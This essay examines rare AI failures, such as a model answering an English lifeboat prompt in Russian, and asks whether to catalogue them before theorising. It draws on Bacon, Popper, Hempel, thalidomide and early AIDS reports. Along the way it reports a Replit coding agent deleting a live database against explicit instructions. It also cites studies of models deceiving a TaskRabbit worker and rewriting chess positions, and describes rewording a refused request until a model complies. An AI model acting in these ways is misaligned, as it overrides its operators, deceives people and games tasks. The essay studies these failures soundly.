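# Rare AI failures: whether to catalogue them before theorising, and whether evaluation misses them

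## Rare failures, incidents and the two questions

A rare AI failure is a fault in an AI system's behaviour that ordinary testing seldom or never reveals, but that appears once enough people use the system. Such failures range in severity from a reply in the wrong language to the deletion of a company's records. They raise two separate questions. The first is whether it is worth collecting cases before anyone has a theory of what causes them. The second is whether developers' usual tests miss them systematically or only occasionally.

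*WeirdChat* (Chowdhury, Laidlaw and colleagues, 2026), a public catalogue of unexpected model behaviours, includes a small example. A prompt in English describes an overcrowded lifeboat that will sink unless one person goes overboard, and asks for a strictly utilitarian analysis and its tensions with virtue ethics. DeepSeek-V4-Flash, a language model with publicly available weights, answered in Russian. The answer was otherwise relevant. It compared the lifeboat to the trolley problem, a thought experiment about diverting a runaway tram so that it kills one person instead of several, and discussed Bentham and Mill. Chowdhury and colleagues say they have no good explanation yet for the switch to Russian.

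One transcript is enough to show that the model doesn't always answer in the language of the question. It doesn't show how often the failure happens, because Chowdhury and colleagues went looking for oddities, or what causes it. The markup tags around the scenario may matter, or the philosophy, or something about lifeboats. Anyone with the prompt can vary these and see what changes, which is probably the most useful thing a single case offers.

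Similar failures have also been studied in other models. *ReCoVeR the Target Language* (2025) uses the term "language confusion" for any answer in a language that the user did not request, including a switch halfway through. *Language Confusion Gate* (2025) provoked such switches in Qwen3-8B, a small model from Alibaba, and examined the candidates for the next token (a word or piece of a word) at the moment of the switch. The wrong-language token was the most probable candidate 56.74% of the time, so in more than half of these cases an unlucky random draw cannot be the explanation. However, a token in the right language was among the top three 99.29% of the time. *Qwen-Scope* (2026) tracks an internal feature associated with Chinese across the tokens around a switch, and measures how often switches occur when that feature is suppressed. It is an open question whether any of these findings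 apply to a DeepSeek model that wrote Russian from its first word. Still, someone who knew this work would have immediately classified the lifeboat answer as language confusion instead of calling it a mystery.

### Incidents, hazards and near misses

The Russian answer is a failure but hardly an incident. An incident is an event that implicates an AI system in harm or near harm. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) compares definitions and reports that the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported cases, uses roughly this one. A hazard is a circumstance that could plausibly lead to an incident but has not yet. A near miss is an event that could have caused harm but did not.

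Definitions of an AI incident differ on whether near misses count. *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms* (Perset and Aranda, 2024), written for the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), limits "incident" to actual harm to health, critical infrastructure, legal rights, property, communities or the environment, and classes near misses as hazards. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) counts them as incidents, and adds that no consensus definition existed as of July 2025. Suppose a coding agent issues a command to erase a customer database and an engineer stops it in time. The event would be an incident under the AI Incident Database's wording but a hazard under the OECD's. The careless permission that let the agent issue the command was already a hazard. The choice of definition matters for rare failures because near misses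 usually outnumber disasters, so a definition that excludes them leaves very little to study.

### Standard evaluation and red teaming

A standard evaluation runs a model on a fixed set of prompts, usually with one or a few answers to each, and reports an average. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, say that a typical set has hundreds to thousands of prompts, while deployed models receive billions of requests a day. They note that a model can pass such a test and later fail either because the test prompts differ in kind from those that users send, or because they are of the same kind but too few.

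Red teaming is the deliberate search, by people or programs, for inputs that make a system fail. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) points out that red teamers can adapt their attempts to the particular system, which a fixed set of prompts cannot do. But the results have no natural denominator, so a successful attack proves that a failure is possible without showing how often it occurs in ordinary use. The same report warns that finding no risks does not show that the risks are low, and that results vary with the make-up of the team, its instructions, the number of rounds and the tools the model can access.

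### Three kinds of rarity

A failure can be rare because almost nobody enters the input that triggers it. Glitch tokens, for example, are fragments of text that some language models cannot repeat, or that derail the whole answer. *Rare LLM behaviours*, a community list, links to large collections of them. A model could fail on such an input every time and still look flawless, because the input hardly ever comes up. Chowdhury and colleagues sampled many answers to the prompts they had found, and report that some behaviours appear in 1% of answers and others appear consistently. If a behaviour is consistent, it is rare only because its prompt is rare.

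A failure can also be a rare answer to an ordinary input. Language models normally choose each token by a weighted random draw, so one question can get a thousand good answers and then a bad one. Jones and colleagues define a prompt's elicitation probability as the chance that one sampled answer shows the behaviour in question, and find that for many prompts it is small but not zero. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, found that some harmful requests with no trick in their wording got a harmful answer only after 10,000 samples or more. Software settings also affect how often a failure appears. A contributor to *Rare LLM behaviours* tried to reproduce the breakdowns that Google's Gemma3-27b shows when a user tells it that its answer is wrong, and they occurred only when the software could draw from all tokens. Many hosting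 services restrict the draw to something like the 64 most probable.

Other failures arise from rare combinations of circumstances in which no single component seems to fail. Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, describe a maintenance assistant whose search tool retrieves a superseded procedure. The language model presents the procedure as current, the technician accepts it, and the repair is done wrong. A test of the language model alone could miss this, because a clear summary of the retrieved page would look correct.

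Multiplying the probabilities of separate steps can greatly underestimate how often they coincide. If each of the three steps had a probability of 1 in 100, an invented figure, and the steps were independent, all three would coincide once in a million jobs. But the steps are unlikely to be independent. If the model presents 90% of the outdated pages it receives as current, and technicians accept 90% of those, all three coincide with a probability of 0.01 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about once in 123 jobs. Pan and colleagues cite experiments in which agents built on the same model tended to fail together, and conclude that one cannot simply multiply the reliabilities of the parts.

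A failure is rare only relative to a reference distribution, the stated population of inputs to which the failure rate refers. *A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation* (2026) gives a reason to state that population explicitly. It argues that the harms red teaming misses are concentrated in non-English languages and non-Western settings, and it calls the difference between the population testers had in mind and the population that uses the system the "threat-model coverage gap". For example, a failure could affect one in five speakers of a language that the test set omits. The evaluation would miss this failure because of the omission, not because the failure is rare, so ten times as many prompts from the same set would not reveal it.

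### Rare events and severe events

The word "tail", for the rare end of a distribution, can be confusing because people use it for both rare events and extremely large losses. A failure can be rare or severe without being both. The Russian answer is unusual but, for most users, only a nuisance. According to *Rare LLM behaviours*, OpenAI's models from GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.5 mentioned goblins and gremlins in their metaphors often enough for people to notice, with no evident harm. *Toward a public science of model behavior* describes a much more severe failure in July 2025, when a coding agent from the company Replit deleted a startup's live database during an explicit freeze on changes. The agent ignored repeated instructions and wiped records for over a thousand companies, but the account doesn't show how often such failures happen.

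Perset and Aranda define risk as a function of an event's probability and the severity of its consequences. A hypothetical comparison of two models shows how much an average score can differ from risk in this sense.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Minor failures, cost 1 each | 2% of uses | 0.5% of uses |
| Severe failures, cost 1,000,000 each | none | 1 in 100,000 uses |
| Uses without any failure | 98% | about 99.5% |
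| Expected cost per use | 0.02 | 0.005 + 10 = about 10 |

Model B has the better average score but costs about 500 times as much to use. A test of 1,000 prompts would have roughly a 1% chance of containing its severe failure even once. If the severe failure did appear, a score that counts failures without weighting them by severity would rise only from five to six. The evaluation therefore has two separate faults, too few samples and no weights, and fixing one would not fix the other.

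The ranking of the two models depends on figures that nobody is likely to know well. Model B becomes the better choice if its severe failure costs less than 1,500. If the cost is 1,000,000, Model B is better only if the severe failure occurs less than about once in 67 million uses. These comparisons assume that expected cost is the right measure, and someone who especially wants to avoid catastrophes would rate Model B even lower.

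Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, measure the frequency and severity of violations separately. One metric is the share of tasks in which an agent breaks no rule, and another is the average severity of the violations, with weights of 0.25 for low, 0.5 for medium and 1 for high. Their safety score is one minus the product of the violation rate and this average severity. They keep it out of their overall reliability score because averaging would hide the danger of an agent that behaves safely 99% of the time and does catastrophic harm in the remaining 1%. The separation is sensible, but the range of severity weights is too narrow. If Model A's failures and Model B's minor ones count as low, and Model B's severe ones as high, Model A gets a safety score of 0.995 and Model B gets 0.9987. Model B, the dangerous one, still scores higher because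 the worst violation can weigh only four times as much as the mildest.

### Two questions that come apart

The first question is whether people should collect and describe failures before they have a theory to explain them. This work produces a catalogue, an organised collection of individual failures, each with its evidence, for later study. The second question is whether standard evaluation systematically misses rare failures. People who favour catalogues also tend to distrust benchmarks, so it is easy to treat an argument for one position as an argument for the other.

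Even if evaluation missed nothing, and a developer knew the exact rate of every failure on every kind of input, the developer might still have no idea why a model answers a lifeboat question in Russian. Carefully collecting wrong-language answers before theorising might be the best way to find out. If tests do miss rare failures, and badly, the remedy might be purely statistical. Jones and colleagues estimate elicitation probabilities on a modest set of prompts and extrapolate to a much larger number, which requires a definition of the behaviour in advance but no catalogue. Or a good theory might predict where the failures lie, so that testers could look there directly.

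Different evidence bears on each question. The best evidence for collecting cases before theorising would be an explanation that came from cases collected without it in mind, and that then predicted new failures or led to a fix. Chowdhury and colleagues hope their transcripts will be a starting point for this kind of investigation. In the lifeboat case, a successful explanation would predict which other English prompts get Russian answers. The number of entries in a catalogue is not evidence either way. The evidence against collecting first would be that explanations kept coming from controlled experiments that did not use the collections, or that collectors had to go back for each new theory and record details they had not thought worth keeping.

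Testing whether evaluation systematically misses rare failures requires comparing failure rates before and after release. Rabanser and colleagues list agents, including Replit's, that had looked capable in internal assessments and then failed in public. These cases show that evaluation misses some failures, as any finite test will. Calling the misses systematic also implies that they recur across systems and tend to make models look safer than they are. Supporting that claim requires the prompts and sample sizes of the pre-release test, and the rate of the same failure in later use. One also has to rule out that the developer saw the failure in testing and released the system anyway.

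Public incident records rarely give the failure rate. Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, explain that a raw count reflects how willing people are to report incidents, how much the systems are used, and how much harm occurs per use. They searched the AI Incident Database for conversations in which chatbots encouraged suicide or self-harm, or failed to discourage it, and found two matching entries for 2024 and twelve for 2025. Three of the twelve were reports of safety tests, and three more were composite accounts, one based on a warning from the American Psychological Association. The sixfold rise is equally compatible with chatbots becoming more dangerous and with chatbots becoming safer while gaining many more users and more press attention.

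## Arguments for and against collecting cases before forming a theory

A collection of incidents may help explain the failures in it even if it cannot be used to calculate a failure rate. Philosophers of science have long disagreed about whether to start collecting cases before having an explanation in mind, and AI researchers have argued for both sides.

The argument for collecting cases first rests on several claims, some more secure than others. People who have a theory look mostly where it predicts something, so they overlook odd cases or explain them away, even though the theory is most likely to be wrong in those cases. A careful record of them can also outlast the theories of its day and may later help someone develop an explanation that nobody had in mind when it was made. Waiting for a theory would therefore waste some of the best evidence.

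### The case for collecting first

It is hard to deny that expectations shape what people notice. The philosopher Karl Popper (1962), in *Conjectures and Refutations*, held that every statement of an observation involves interpretation in the light of theories. For example, he said that most people who dissected the heart before William Harvey, who worked out the circulation of the blood, observed the wrong things because they saw what they expected to see.

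In *The New Organon* (1620), a book on how to investigate nature, Francis Bacon complained that people draw general principles from a few familiar cases. When a contrary case turns up, they rescue the principle with a "frivolous distinction" instead of correcting it. A developer who is convinced that a model is safe can do the same with bad transcripts, saying that one involved a trick prompt, another came from an old version, and a third was an unlucky random draw. Each excuse may be true, but someone should count how many the developer has used to defend the claim that the model is safe.

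Bacon proposed collecting what he called deviating instances, the errors and prodigies in which nature departs from its ordinary course. He wanted people to record everything "new, rare, and unusual" and to investigate each deviation until they found its cause. He thought that someone who knows the deviations will describe the ordinary course more accurately. A person who understands how a deviation came about should also be able to produce it on purpose. He distrusted reports that depended on religion, and those of alchemists and writers on natural magic, whom he considered too fond of fables. Screenshots of chatbot conversations on social media probably deserve similar suspicion, because they are easy to crop or fake.

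A single contrary case can also refute a universal rule, which no number of agreeing cases can prove. Popper gives the example that one statement about the perihelion of Mercury, the point of its orbit closest to the sun, can contradict Kepler's laws. Similarly, the single Russian answer about the lifeboat refutes a rule that a million English answers could not prove. But most claims about language models concern what a model nearly always does, and one case cannot refute those.

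A case is an anomaly only relative to some expectation, so this argument supports collecting cases that conflict with an existing theory more than it supports collecting cases before any theory exists. But common sense may provide enough of an expectation, since people would find a Russian answer to an English question odd even without a theory of language models.

Old records sometimes serve new theories. In the late sixteenth century, Tycho Brahe spent decades measuring the positions of the planets, which he believed circled the sun while the sun circled the Earth. Johannes Kepler later used his measurements to work out that the planets, including the Earth, follow ellipses around the sun. But Kepler was fortunate that Brahe had recorded the quantity he needed, and very precisely. Someone who collects AI failures does not yet know what a later theory will need them to record.

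Friedrich Steinle's *Entering New Fields* (1997) gives a different reason to start without a theory. Sometimes no theory exists, and scientists may even lack the concepts to state one. They have to develop those concepts before they can test a hypothesis. Steinle calls their work in such periods exploratory experimentation. *The epistemological significance of exploratory experimentation*, by Beauchemin and Staley, quotes his guidelines, which include varying many parameters systematically, looking for stable empirical rules, and finding a suitable way to represent them. Exploratory experimentation is much more active than filing reports, because the experimenter keeps making new cases.

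### AI researchers who favour observation

The AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris argued for this kind of work in *The case for becoming a black-box investigator of language models* (2022). He compared research on a model's internal computations to neuroscience. He thought more people should do the equivalent of psychology by studying models as black boxes, learning how they work from their inputs and outputs alone.

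Quentin Feuillade--Montixi (2023), in *Studying The Alien Mind*, compares the study of language models with the study of animals, where some researchers run controlled experiments and others, like Jane Goodall with her chimpanzees, spend years observing. He wants both, but thinks AI researchers undervalue observation. In one of his examples, a chat model is supposed to refuse requests for illegal advice, such as how to hotwire a car. The investigator rewords the request until the model answers, then varies the remoteness of the place, the panic in the wording and the length of the prompt, one at a time. Longer requests and those that looked more like a real emergency tended to work better.

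An investigator can restore a conversation with a model exactly and continue it differently, unless the company has since changed the model behind the same name. This would be impossible with a chimpanzee, which remembers the previous attempt. But the example is a rather weak defence of collecting cases before theorising, because by the second or third rewording, a few minutes after the first observation, the investigator is already testing guesses.

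Shallow Review's *Model psychopathology*, an entry in a survey of AI safety research, describes oddities such as glitch tokens and the reversal curse as "vital data for theory". (A model with the reversal curse has learned that A is B but often cannot answer that B is A.) The entry compares these oddities to aphasia, the loss of language after brain damage, which has an important role in cognitive science. Researchers learned so much from aphasia partly because they could match a patient's symptoms with a damaged region of the brain, at first by autopsy. They cannot match a strange transcript with a model's internals if its weights are secret. DeepSeek-V4-Flash suits the comparison better because its weights are public, so researchers can look inside.

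The same entry estimates that only 5 to 20 people study such phenomena full-time. Amateurs may add to that number. Anna Salamon, who calls herself a beginner, reports in *Takes from two months as an aspiring LLM naturalist* that playing with language models had become much easier within a year.

### Observation needs a question

Darwin thought the advice to collect facts without theorising was ignorant. In 1861 a critic wished that Darwin had published only his facts. In *To Henry Fawcett*, a letter to a supporter, Darwin recalled that people had once wanted geologists only to observe. Someone had remarked that a geologist might then as well count the pebbles in a gravel pit and describe their colours. Darwin thought that "all observation must be for or against some view" if it is to be useful.

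Popper made the point with a demonstration, which Murphy (2025) retells. He told a group of physicists in Vienna to take pencil and paper, observe carefully, and write down what they observed. The obvious response is to ask what to observe.

Carl Hempel argued against narrow inductivism in *Philosophy of Natural Science* (1966). This is the idea that scientists first record all the facts, without guessing which ones matter, then classify them and derive generalisations. Nobody could finish recording all the facts. Scientists could record only the relevant ones, but Hempel argued that a problem alone does not determine which facts are relevant, and that scientists also need a tentative answer to it. Classification raises the same difficulty, since people can sort any collection in countless ways.

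Hempel's argument applies to the lifeboat case. A record of it could include the prompt, the model version, the settings, the hosting company, the time of day, and the other requests the server was processing. Most collectors would leave out the last two because of what they believe about language models, and those beliefs are already a modest theory. They might be wrong to leave out the other requests, because servers process requests in batches, and the size of a batch can slightly change the arithmetic and occasionally the answer.

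The objection succeeds against collecting everything with no ideas at all, but few people propose that. Beauchemin and Staley report a general consensus that exploratory experimentation is not free of theory. Some philosophers hold that such experimentation lacks only a theory of the phenomenon under study. On that view, someone who knows how models choose tokens can explore language switching without any idea why it happens.

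Popper's account also leaves room for collecting cases. According to Critical Rationalism's *Summary of Popper's lectures at the LSE*, he taught that science starts from problems rather than observations, and proceeds through tentative solutions and the elimination of errors to new problems. An unexplained Russian answer is a problem in this sense, so a catalogue of anomalies is more like a list of problems than a set of observations made without a question in mind.

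Hempel would reply that a list of problems doesn't determine what to write down about each. But his own main example supports this less clearly. In the 1840s Ignaz Semmelweis was trying to find out why so many women in one of Vienna's maternity wards died of childbed fever, and he had already rejected several explanations. Then a student's scalpel wounded a colleague during an autopsy, and the colleague died with similar symptoms. This gave Semmelweis the idea that doctors were carrying matter from corpses to their patients. None of his hypotheses had led him to look at that death, but he recognised its importance only because he had been working on the question for so long.

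A modern footnote to Darwin's letter describes another case that both sides could cite. Hermann Trautschold, a naturalist in Moscow, had known for several years about transitional forms among the Jurassic fossils near the city. He attached no value to them until he read *On the Origin of Species* in German, and then he described them in a paper. The theory showed him why they mattered, as Darwin would have predicted, but he already knew where to find them. In the paper's margins, Darwin noted beside one list that all the varieties seemed to come from the same middle bed, and beside another series that these varieties led to a species in a lower bed. A lower bed is normally older, so the shapes of the shells would have been of little help to him without a record of the layers they came from.

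### Striking anecdotes invite over-interpretation

George Romanes, a younger friend of Darwin's, filled *Animal Intelligence* (1882) with stories about clever animals, many of them from correspondents. He was careful about his sources, preferring observers whose names he knew and looking for independent reports when he didn't. In one story, a cat jumped up to a door, held on, pressed down the thumb latch with a paw and pushed with its hind legs. Romanes concluded that the cat had watched people and reasoned that a paw could do what a hand does.

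The psychologist Conwy Lloyd Morgan answered this kind of reasoning in 1894 with a rule now called Morgan's canon: do not explain an action by a higher mental faculty if a lower one is enough. His own fox terrier could lift the latch of a gate with its head and walk out. Morgan had watched it put its head through the railings at one place after another until it happened to lift the latch, and then gradually get better at it. A visitor who had not seen this might have credited the dog with understanding latches. Romanes's description of the cat may have been accurate, but it lacked the history of the behaviour, which Morgan needed to choose between explanations.

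In *Lessons from a Chimp*, Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues (2025) find the same weakness in 1960s and 1970s attempts to teach apes language and in research on AI scheming, which they define as the covert and strategic pursuit of goals that conflict with what people want. The chimpanzee Washoe learned 132 signs and became famous for signing "water bird" when she first saw a swan, but her observers recorded such feats without estimating how often they would occur by chance. Washoe might have signed "water" and then "bird" because she could see both.

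Herb Terrace, who taught a chimpanzee called Nim, documented every interaction between Nim and his trainers. When he reviewed the videos, he found that the trainers were unconsciously prompting the signs they hoped for. Nim's famous 16-sign sentence consisted of repeated requests for an orange and used only five different words.

Summerfield and colleagues see similar problems in the scheming research available in mid-2025. The story that GPT-4 hired a worker on the website TaskRabbit and deceived him into solving a CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to keep out bots, is often repeated without mentioning that a researcher suggested TaskRabbit and did the browsing, or that the transcript isn't public. Another study reported that language models cheated at chess against a strong program. Summerfield and colleagues accept this for OpenAI's o3, which tried to rewrite the position on the board in 74% of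 games. But the study's definition of a hack also covered unexpected moves, which could include bad ones.

One reply is that a single case can prove that something is possible, and possibility is what matters when the harm could be severe. Summerfield and colleagues answer with the example of a tennis player who calls a good serve out. The player may be cheating or mistaken, and only a pattern of calls will show which. They are right that one case can't establish motive or frequency, but motive may not matter much to someone deciding what to do next. If a coding agent has deleted a live database once, its operator has good reason to restrict its permissions before anyone knows whether it will happen again.

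The ape research also suggests that keeping a fuller record helps correct misleading anecdotes. Because Terrace had kept records of the dull interactions as well as the impressive ones, he was able to disprove his own hope that Nim would one day interpret for wild chimpanzees. Researchers can also overreact to misleading anecdotes. Asterisk's *Are We Smart Enough to Know How Smart AIs Are* describes Clever Hans, a horse that appeared to do arithmetic but was reading the questioner's body language. It presents behaviourism, the attempt to explain behaviour without reference to thoughts or feelings, as a response to that sort of credulity. In 1913 its founder, John Watson, called on psychologists to stop referring to consciousness altogether. An AI researcher who refused to record any behaviour that looked like deception, for fear of over-interpreting it, would be making a similar mistake.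 The researcher could instead record what the model wrote and did, and use the word "deception" only when interpreting that record.

### Studying only failures

Erik Hollnagel, a safety researcher, objects to focusing on failure. In *Safety-I and Safety-II* (2014) he argues that work usually goes well because people keep adjusting to circumstances, and that the same adjustments occasionally make it go badly. If a process fails once in 10,000 times, someone who investigates only the failure ignores the 9,999 times much the same process succeeded. He calls the approach that studies how things go right Safety-II.

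This objection is serious for catalogues of AI failures. Suppose collectors try 10,000 prompts, 8,000 of them with markup tags, and find 50 wrong-language answers, 40 of them to prompts with tags. The failure rate is 0.5% both with tags (40 in 8,000) and without (10 in 2,000), so the tags made no difference. Nobody could discover this from a catalogue of the 50 failures alone, and the tags might look like the cause because they appear in 40 of them. The same problem arises with coding agents that act without asking for confirmation, because users usually like this behaviour and a catalogue of failures would omit those cases.

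Hollnagel meant his approach to complement the study of failures, and a catalogue can accommodate it by storing successes next to failures. If a model answers in the wrong language, the successes would be its right-language answers to the same prompt and to slightly different ones. These are easy to obtain from a language model, so the objection is easier to meet for AI failures than in a hospital. The objection has less force for a glitch token that disrupts every answer, because that input has no successes to study, although similar tokens that work normally would still be a useful comparison.

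### Both sides on one anomaly

Hans Christian Ørsted's discovery in 1820 that an electric current moves a compass needle is a good test case because historians know what happened next. *Research Practice, Experiment, and Concept Formation* (2016), the introduction to Steinle's book on the episode, describes how physicists across Europe easily repeated the experiment but struggled to describe the result. They were used to explaining forces as attraction or repulsion, but the needle turned to lie across the wire, and it turned the opposite way if the wire ran below it instead of above. Although the equipment was just a battery, a wire and a needle, a description of the set-up often took half a page, with compass directions for the position of the battery and the experimenter, and applied only to that one arrangement.

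Someone who favours collecting first can argue that nobody could have tested a good hypothesis about this effect in the summer of 1820, because nobody had the words to state one. In Paris, André-Marie Ampère kept varying the arrangement, partly with a needle that the Earth's magnetism could not turn. He arrived at a single rule that covered many arrangements without referring to compass directions. If an imaginary swimmer in the wire moves with the current and faces the needle, the needle's north pole turns towards the swimmer's left.

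The other side can reply that theory was there from the start. Ørsted had suspected for years that electricity and magnetism were connected, which gave him a reason to bring a needle near a wire. Ampère varied the things he thought might affect a needle and ignored many others. The observations also didn't settle which theory was right. By the end of 1821, Ampère and Michael Faraday, in London, had laid the foundations of two incompatible theories, though each knew at least something of the other's work. Ampère's theory had forces acting at a distance between tiny elements of current, while Faraday's had lines of force that acted only through contact. Physicists were still arguing about the two approaches in the second half of the century.

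Popper could describe each new position of the wire as a small conjecture and its test. Beauchemin and Staley respond to a related criticism by the philosopher Jutta Schickore, who says that writers on exploratory experiments have described how scientists work but have not shown how this produces knowledge in any way that falsificationists overlook. They answer that exploration has its own aims, so the risks of error should be assessed differently. That seems right for anomalies. Someone exploring can tolerate many false leads but not a filter that removes the surprises, while someone testing one hypothesis may prefer a strict filter.

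The collectors better explain how Ampère got his concepts, while the theorists better explain why Ørsted looked for a link between electricity and magnetism and why the dispute lasted so long. The episode gives little support to large catalogues, because Ampère and Faraday made progress by varying one anomaly many times. A list of unrelated curiosities from other laboratories would hardly have helped them. The episode is also a success, and a selection of successes cannot show how often exploration leads nowhere.

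### Collecting under provisional categories

A moderate position withstands most of these objections. Researchers can collect cases early, under loose categories that they expect to revise, as long as they keep the raw record and test each explanation on new cases.

For the lifeboat answer, the raw record would be the exact prompt with its tags, the model version, the settings, the hosting service, and every answer sampled, including the English ones. This is more than anyone needs today, but a developer may withdraw a model, after which missing details can't be recovered. Collectors still have to choose what to record. Beauchemin and Staley discuss Koray Karaca's account of ATLAS, an experiment at the Large Hadron Collider. Its physicists use theory to decide which data to keep, but they choose their criteria to widen the range of possible findings. A catalogue could do the same by accepting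 any answer that a competent reader would not have predicted, as well as failures that fit a known type.

Categories should describe behaviour without assuming a cause, so "answered in Russian" is a better label than "refused to use English". "Language confusion" may turn out to have one cause when it starts with the first word and another when it starts halfway through. Someone with the transcripts could then quickly split the category, but someone with only the labels would be left with categories based on the old theory. Similarly, a reader with the full games from the chess study can count the hacks again, leaving out the unexpected moves.

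New cases are necessary because people can nearly always find some pattern in the old ones. Suppose a researcher records 20 independent features of each prompt, none related to the failure, and flags each one that passes a statistical test with a 5% false-positive rate. The probability of flagging at least one is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. If the researcher then tests one flagged feature on new cases, the probability that it passes by chance is only 5%.

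If the markup tags caused the Russian answer in the lifeboat case, other English prompts should get Russian answers more often with tags than without. If the subject caused it, other lifeboat prompts should get Russian answers with or without tags. Whoever suspects either cause should write down the prediction before running the prompts. If both predictions are wrong, the transcript stays in the collection with a note of what was tried, so that the next person doesn't repeat it.

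## What case reports have achieved in medicine and aviation

Medicine and aviation have collected reports of individual cases for decades, and medical researchers have counted how many of the reports in their field turned out to be right. This provides evidence, in addition to the philosophical arguments, about whether collecting cases produces knowledge. A case report is a detailed account of one failure, its circumstances and its possible causes. In medicine it usually describes one patient or a handful, with an unexpected illness or a suspected adverse reaction to a drug.

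### Thalidomide

Doctors first used thalidomide in 1956 for influenza, then as a sedative, and later for nausea in pregnancy, according to *William McBride* (UNSW Embryology). They assumed that no drug crossed the placenta unless it killed the mother. According to *Thalidomide and Congenital Abnormalities*, they believed this despite experimental evidence against it, and companies did not test drugs on pregnant animals for birth defects. An overdose of thalidomide wasn't fatal, so people considered it safe.

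An early warning about thalidomide concerned nerve damage rather than harm to babies. Frances Kelsey, who was reviewing the application to sell the drug in the United States, had already asked the manufacturer for better evidence. Early in 1961 she read a report in the *British Medical Journal* of painful nerve damage in long-term users, as WETA's *Frances Oldham Kelsey* (2026) describes.

Two doctors independently noticed the birth defects. William McBride, an obstetrician in Sydney, had prescribed thalidomide liberally and then delivered babies without limbs. In Germany, the paediatrician Widukind Lenz heard of several such babies, some of them children of colleagues. Lenz suspected the drug because one of the mothers had felt tingling and weakness in her hands and feet while taking it (Vandenbroucke 2003, *Thalidomide*, James Lind Library).

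Lenz then went beyond case reports. He found that 41 of 46 mothers of affected babies had taken thalidomide in early pregnancy, and presented this in Düsseldorf on 18 November 1961, according to Sydney University Press. That figure alone is weak evidence, because most mothers of healthy babies might have taken the drug too. Lenz therefore compared the rate of the defect among users with the rate expected in the general population, and worked out which part of pregnancy carried the greatest risk.

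Defenders of thalidomide pointed out that some women who took it had healthy babies, while some mothers of affected babies couldn't remember taking it. Understanding Animal Research's *Sixty years on* explains how later findings answered both objections. The drug does its damage only during a certain stage of pregnancy, and some women had taken it unknowingly in a flu remedy called Grippex.

McBride's three-paragraph letter appeared in *The Lancet* on 16 December 1961. In it, he compared a normal rate of congenital abnormalities of about 1.5% with severe malformations in about one in five babies whose mothers had taken thalidomide. The drug had been off the British market for two weeks by then, so the letter can't have caused the withdrawal there, although both doctors had warned the company earlier. The epidemic stopped about eight months after the withdrawals, roughly when the last exposed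 pregnancies would have ended. That timing is very hard to explain if something else caused the epidemic. Experimenters later produced similar abnormalities in rabbits.

Doctors found the answer by paying attention to strange cases, even though the prevailing theory pointed away from it. But the signal was unusually easy to notice. Vandenbroucke attributes the detection to the defect being visually striking and almost unheard of. If a drug instead doubled the rate of a defect that normally affects one baby in 100, an obstetrician who delivered 200 exposed babies would see, on average, four cases instead of two, and would probably think nothing of it.

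### The first AIDS cases

In June 1981 the Centers for Disease Control (CDC), the US public health agency, published a short report on five young gay men in Los Angeles who had *Pneumocystis* pneumonia. Two of them had died. CDC's *Pneumocystis Pneumonia* (1981) noted that this infection occurred almost exclusively in people with severely weakened immune systems, and that these men had no apparent reason for such weakness. The men did not know one another.

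CDC staff were already worried. The agency was the only American source of pentamidine, an unlicensed drug for this pneumonia, and the employee who distributed it had flagged unusual requests from New York. James Curran, who led the agency's AIDS work, told Healio (2006) that the patients had no cancer or other underlying condition. The employee could recognise an odd request because every request in the country went to the same office.

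The five cases suggested several explanations. All the men had used inhalant drugs, and all had signs of cytomegalovirus, a common virus that can temporarily weaken immunity. The report proposed that some shared exposure, possibly through sex, had damaged their immune systems. It did not attribute the damage to cytomegalovirus, because nobody had published figures comparing immune function in healthy gay men with and without the virus, and the five cases could not provide that comparison.

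A month later, CDC's *Kaposi's Sarcoma and Pneumocystis Pneumonia Among Homosexual Men* (1981) added ten more pneumonia cases in California, along with cases of a rare cancer. The agency set up a task force, wrote a case definition (a rule for deciding which patients count), and searched actively for more cases. This work soon established that the syndrome was new and spreading fast. CDC's *A Cluster of Kaposi's Sarcoma and Pneumocystis carinii Pneumonia* describes 19 cases reported in and around Los Angeles by April 1982. Investigators interviewed the eight patients who were still alive to look for links between them.

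By the end of 1982 doctors had also found the syndrome in people who injected drugs, recipients of blood products, women and infants. This pattern strongly indicated that the cause spread through sex and blood. If CDC had counted only gay men, as the first five cases might have suggested, it would have missed the cases that mattered most for finding the cause. In a note that CDC added to the report in 1996, Curran points out that official advice on sex and blood donation came 21 months after the first report, before anyone had published the discovery of the virus now called HIV. Isolating the virus then made blood tests and specific treatments possible.

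This is an excellent example of collecting cases under a provisional category. The investigators grouped patients by their illness without assuming a cause, and they learned enough to protect people before they found it. But the five case reports didn't achieve this alone. Within weeks, a team had the job of following them up.

### How many reports turn out to be right

The case reports that raised suspicions about thalidomide and AIDS are famous because the suspicions were correct and important. *Case reports describing treatments in the emergency medicine literature* gives examples of misleading reports, such as those that led to freezing the stomach as a treatment for bleeding ulcers. A fair estimate of how often case reports are right has to use a set of reports chosen without regard to how they turned out.

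Venning (1982), in *Validity of anecdotal reports of suspected adverse drug reactions*, identified 52 reports in four leading medical journals from 1963 that each seemed to be the first alert to a reaction. He checked 18 years later what had become of them, searching textbooks, two databases of published research and the British government's files. Five were deliberate studies of effects that doctors already had reason to expect. The other 47 were essentially anecdotes, many about a single patient.

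| Anecdotal reports from 1963 | Number | Status in 1982 |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate reactions, reactions where the drug was applied, and known reactions to a new form or brand | 14 | Cause never in doubt |
| Other reactions, with convincing evidence in the report | 14 | Accepted on that evidence |
| Other reactions, without convincing evidence | 19 | 7 verified, 12 not |

Venning counted 35 of the 47 reports (74%) as clearly correct. The other 12 were unverified, though he had no absolute proof that any of them was wrong. But he counted 28 of the 35 as correct because he found the evidence in the original report convincing. Only the other 19 really needed checking, and 18 years of further experience confirmed just 7 of them (37%). He thought that, at worst, about two-thirds of such reports were false alarms, and that regulators shouldn't act on them without more evidence.

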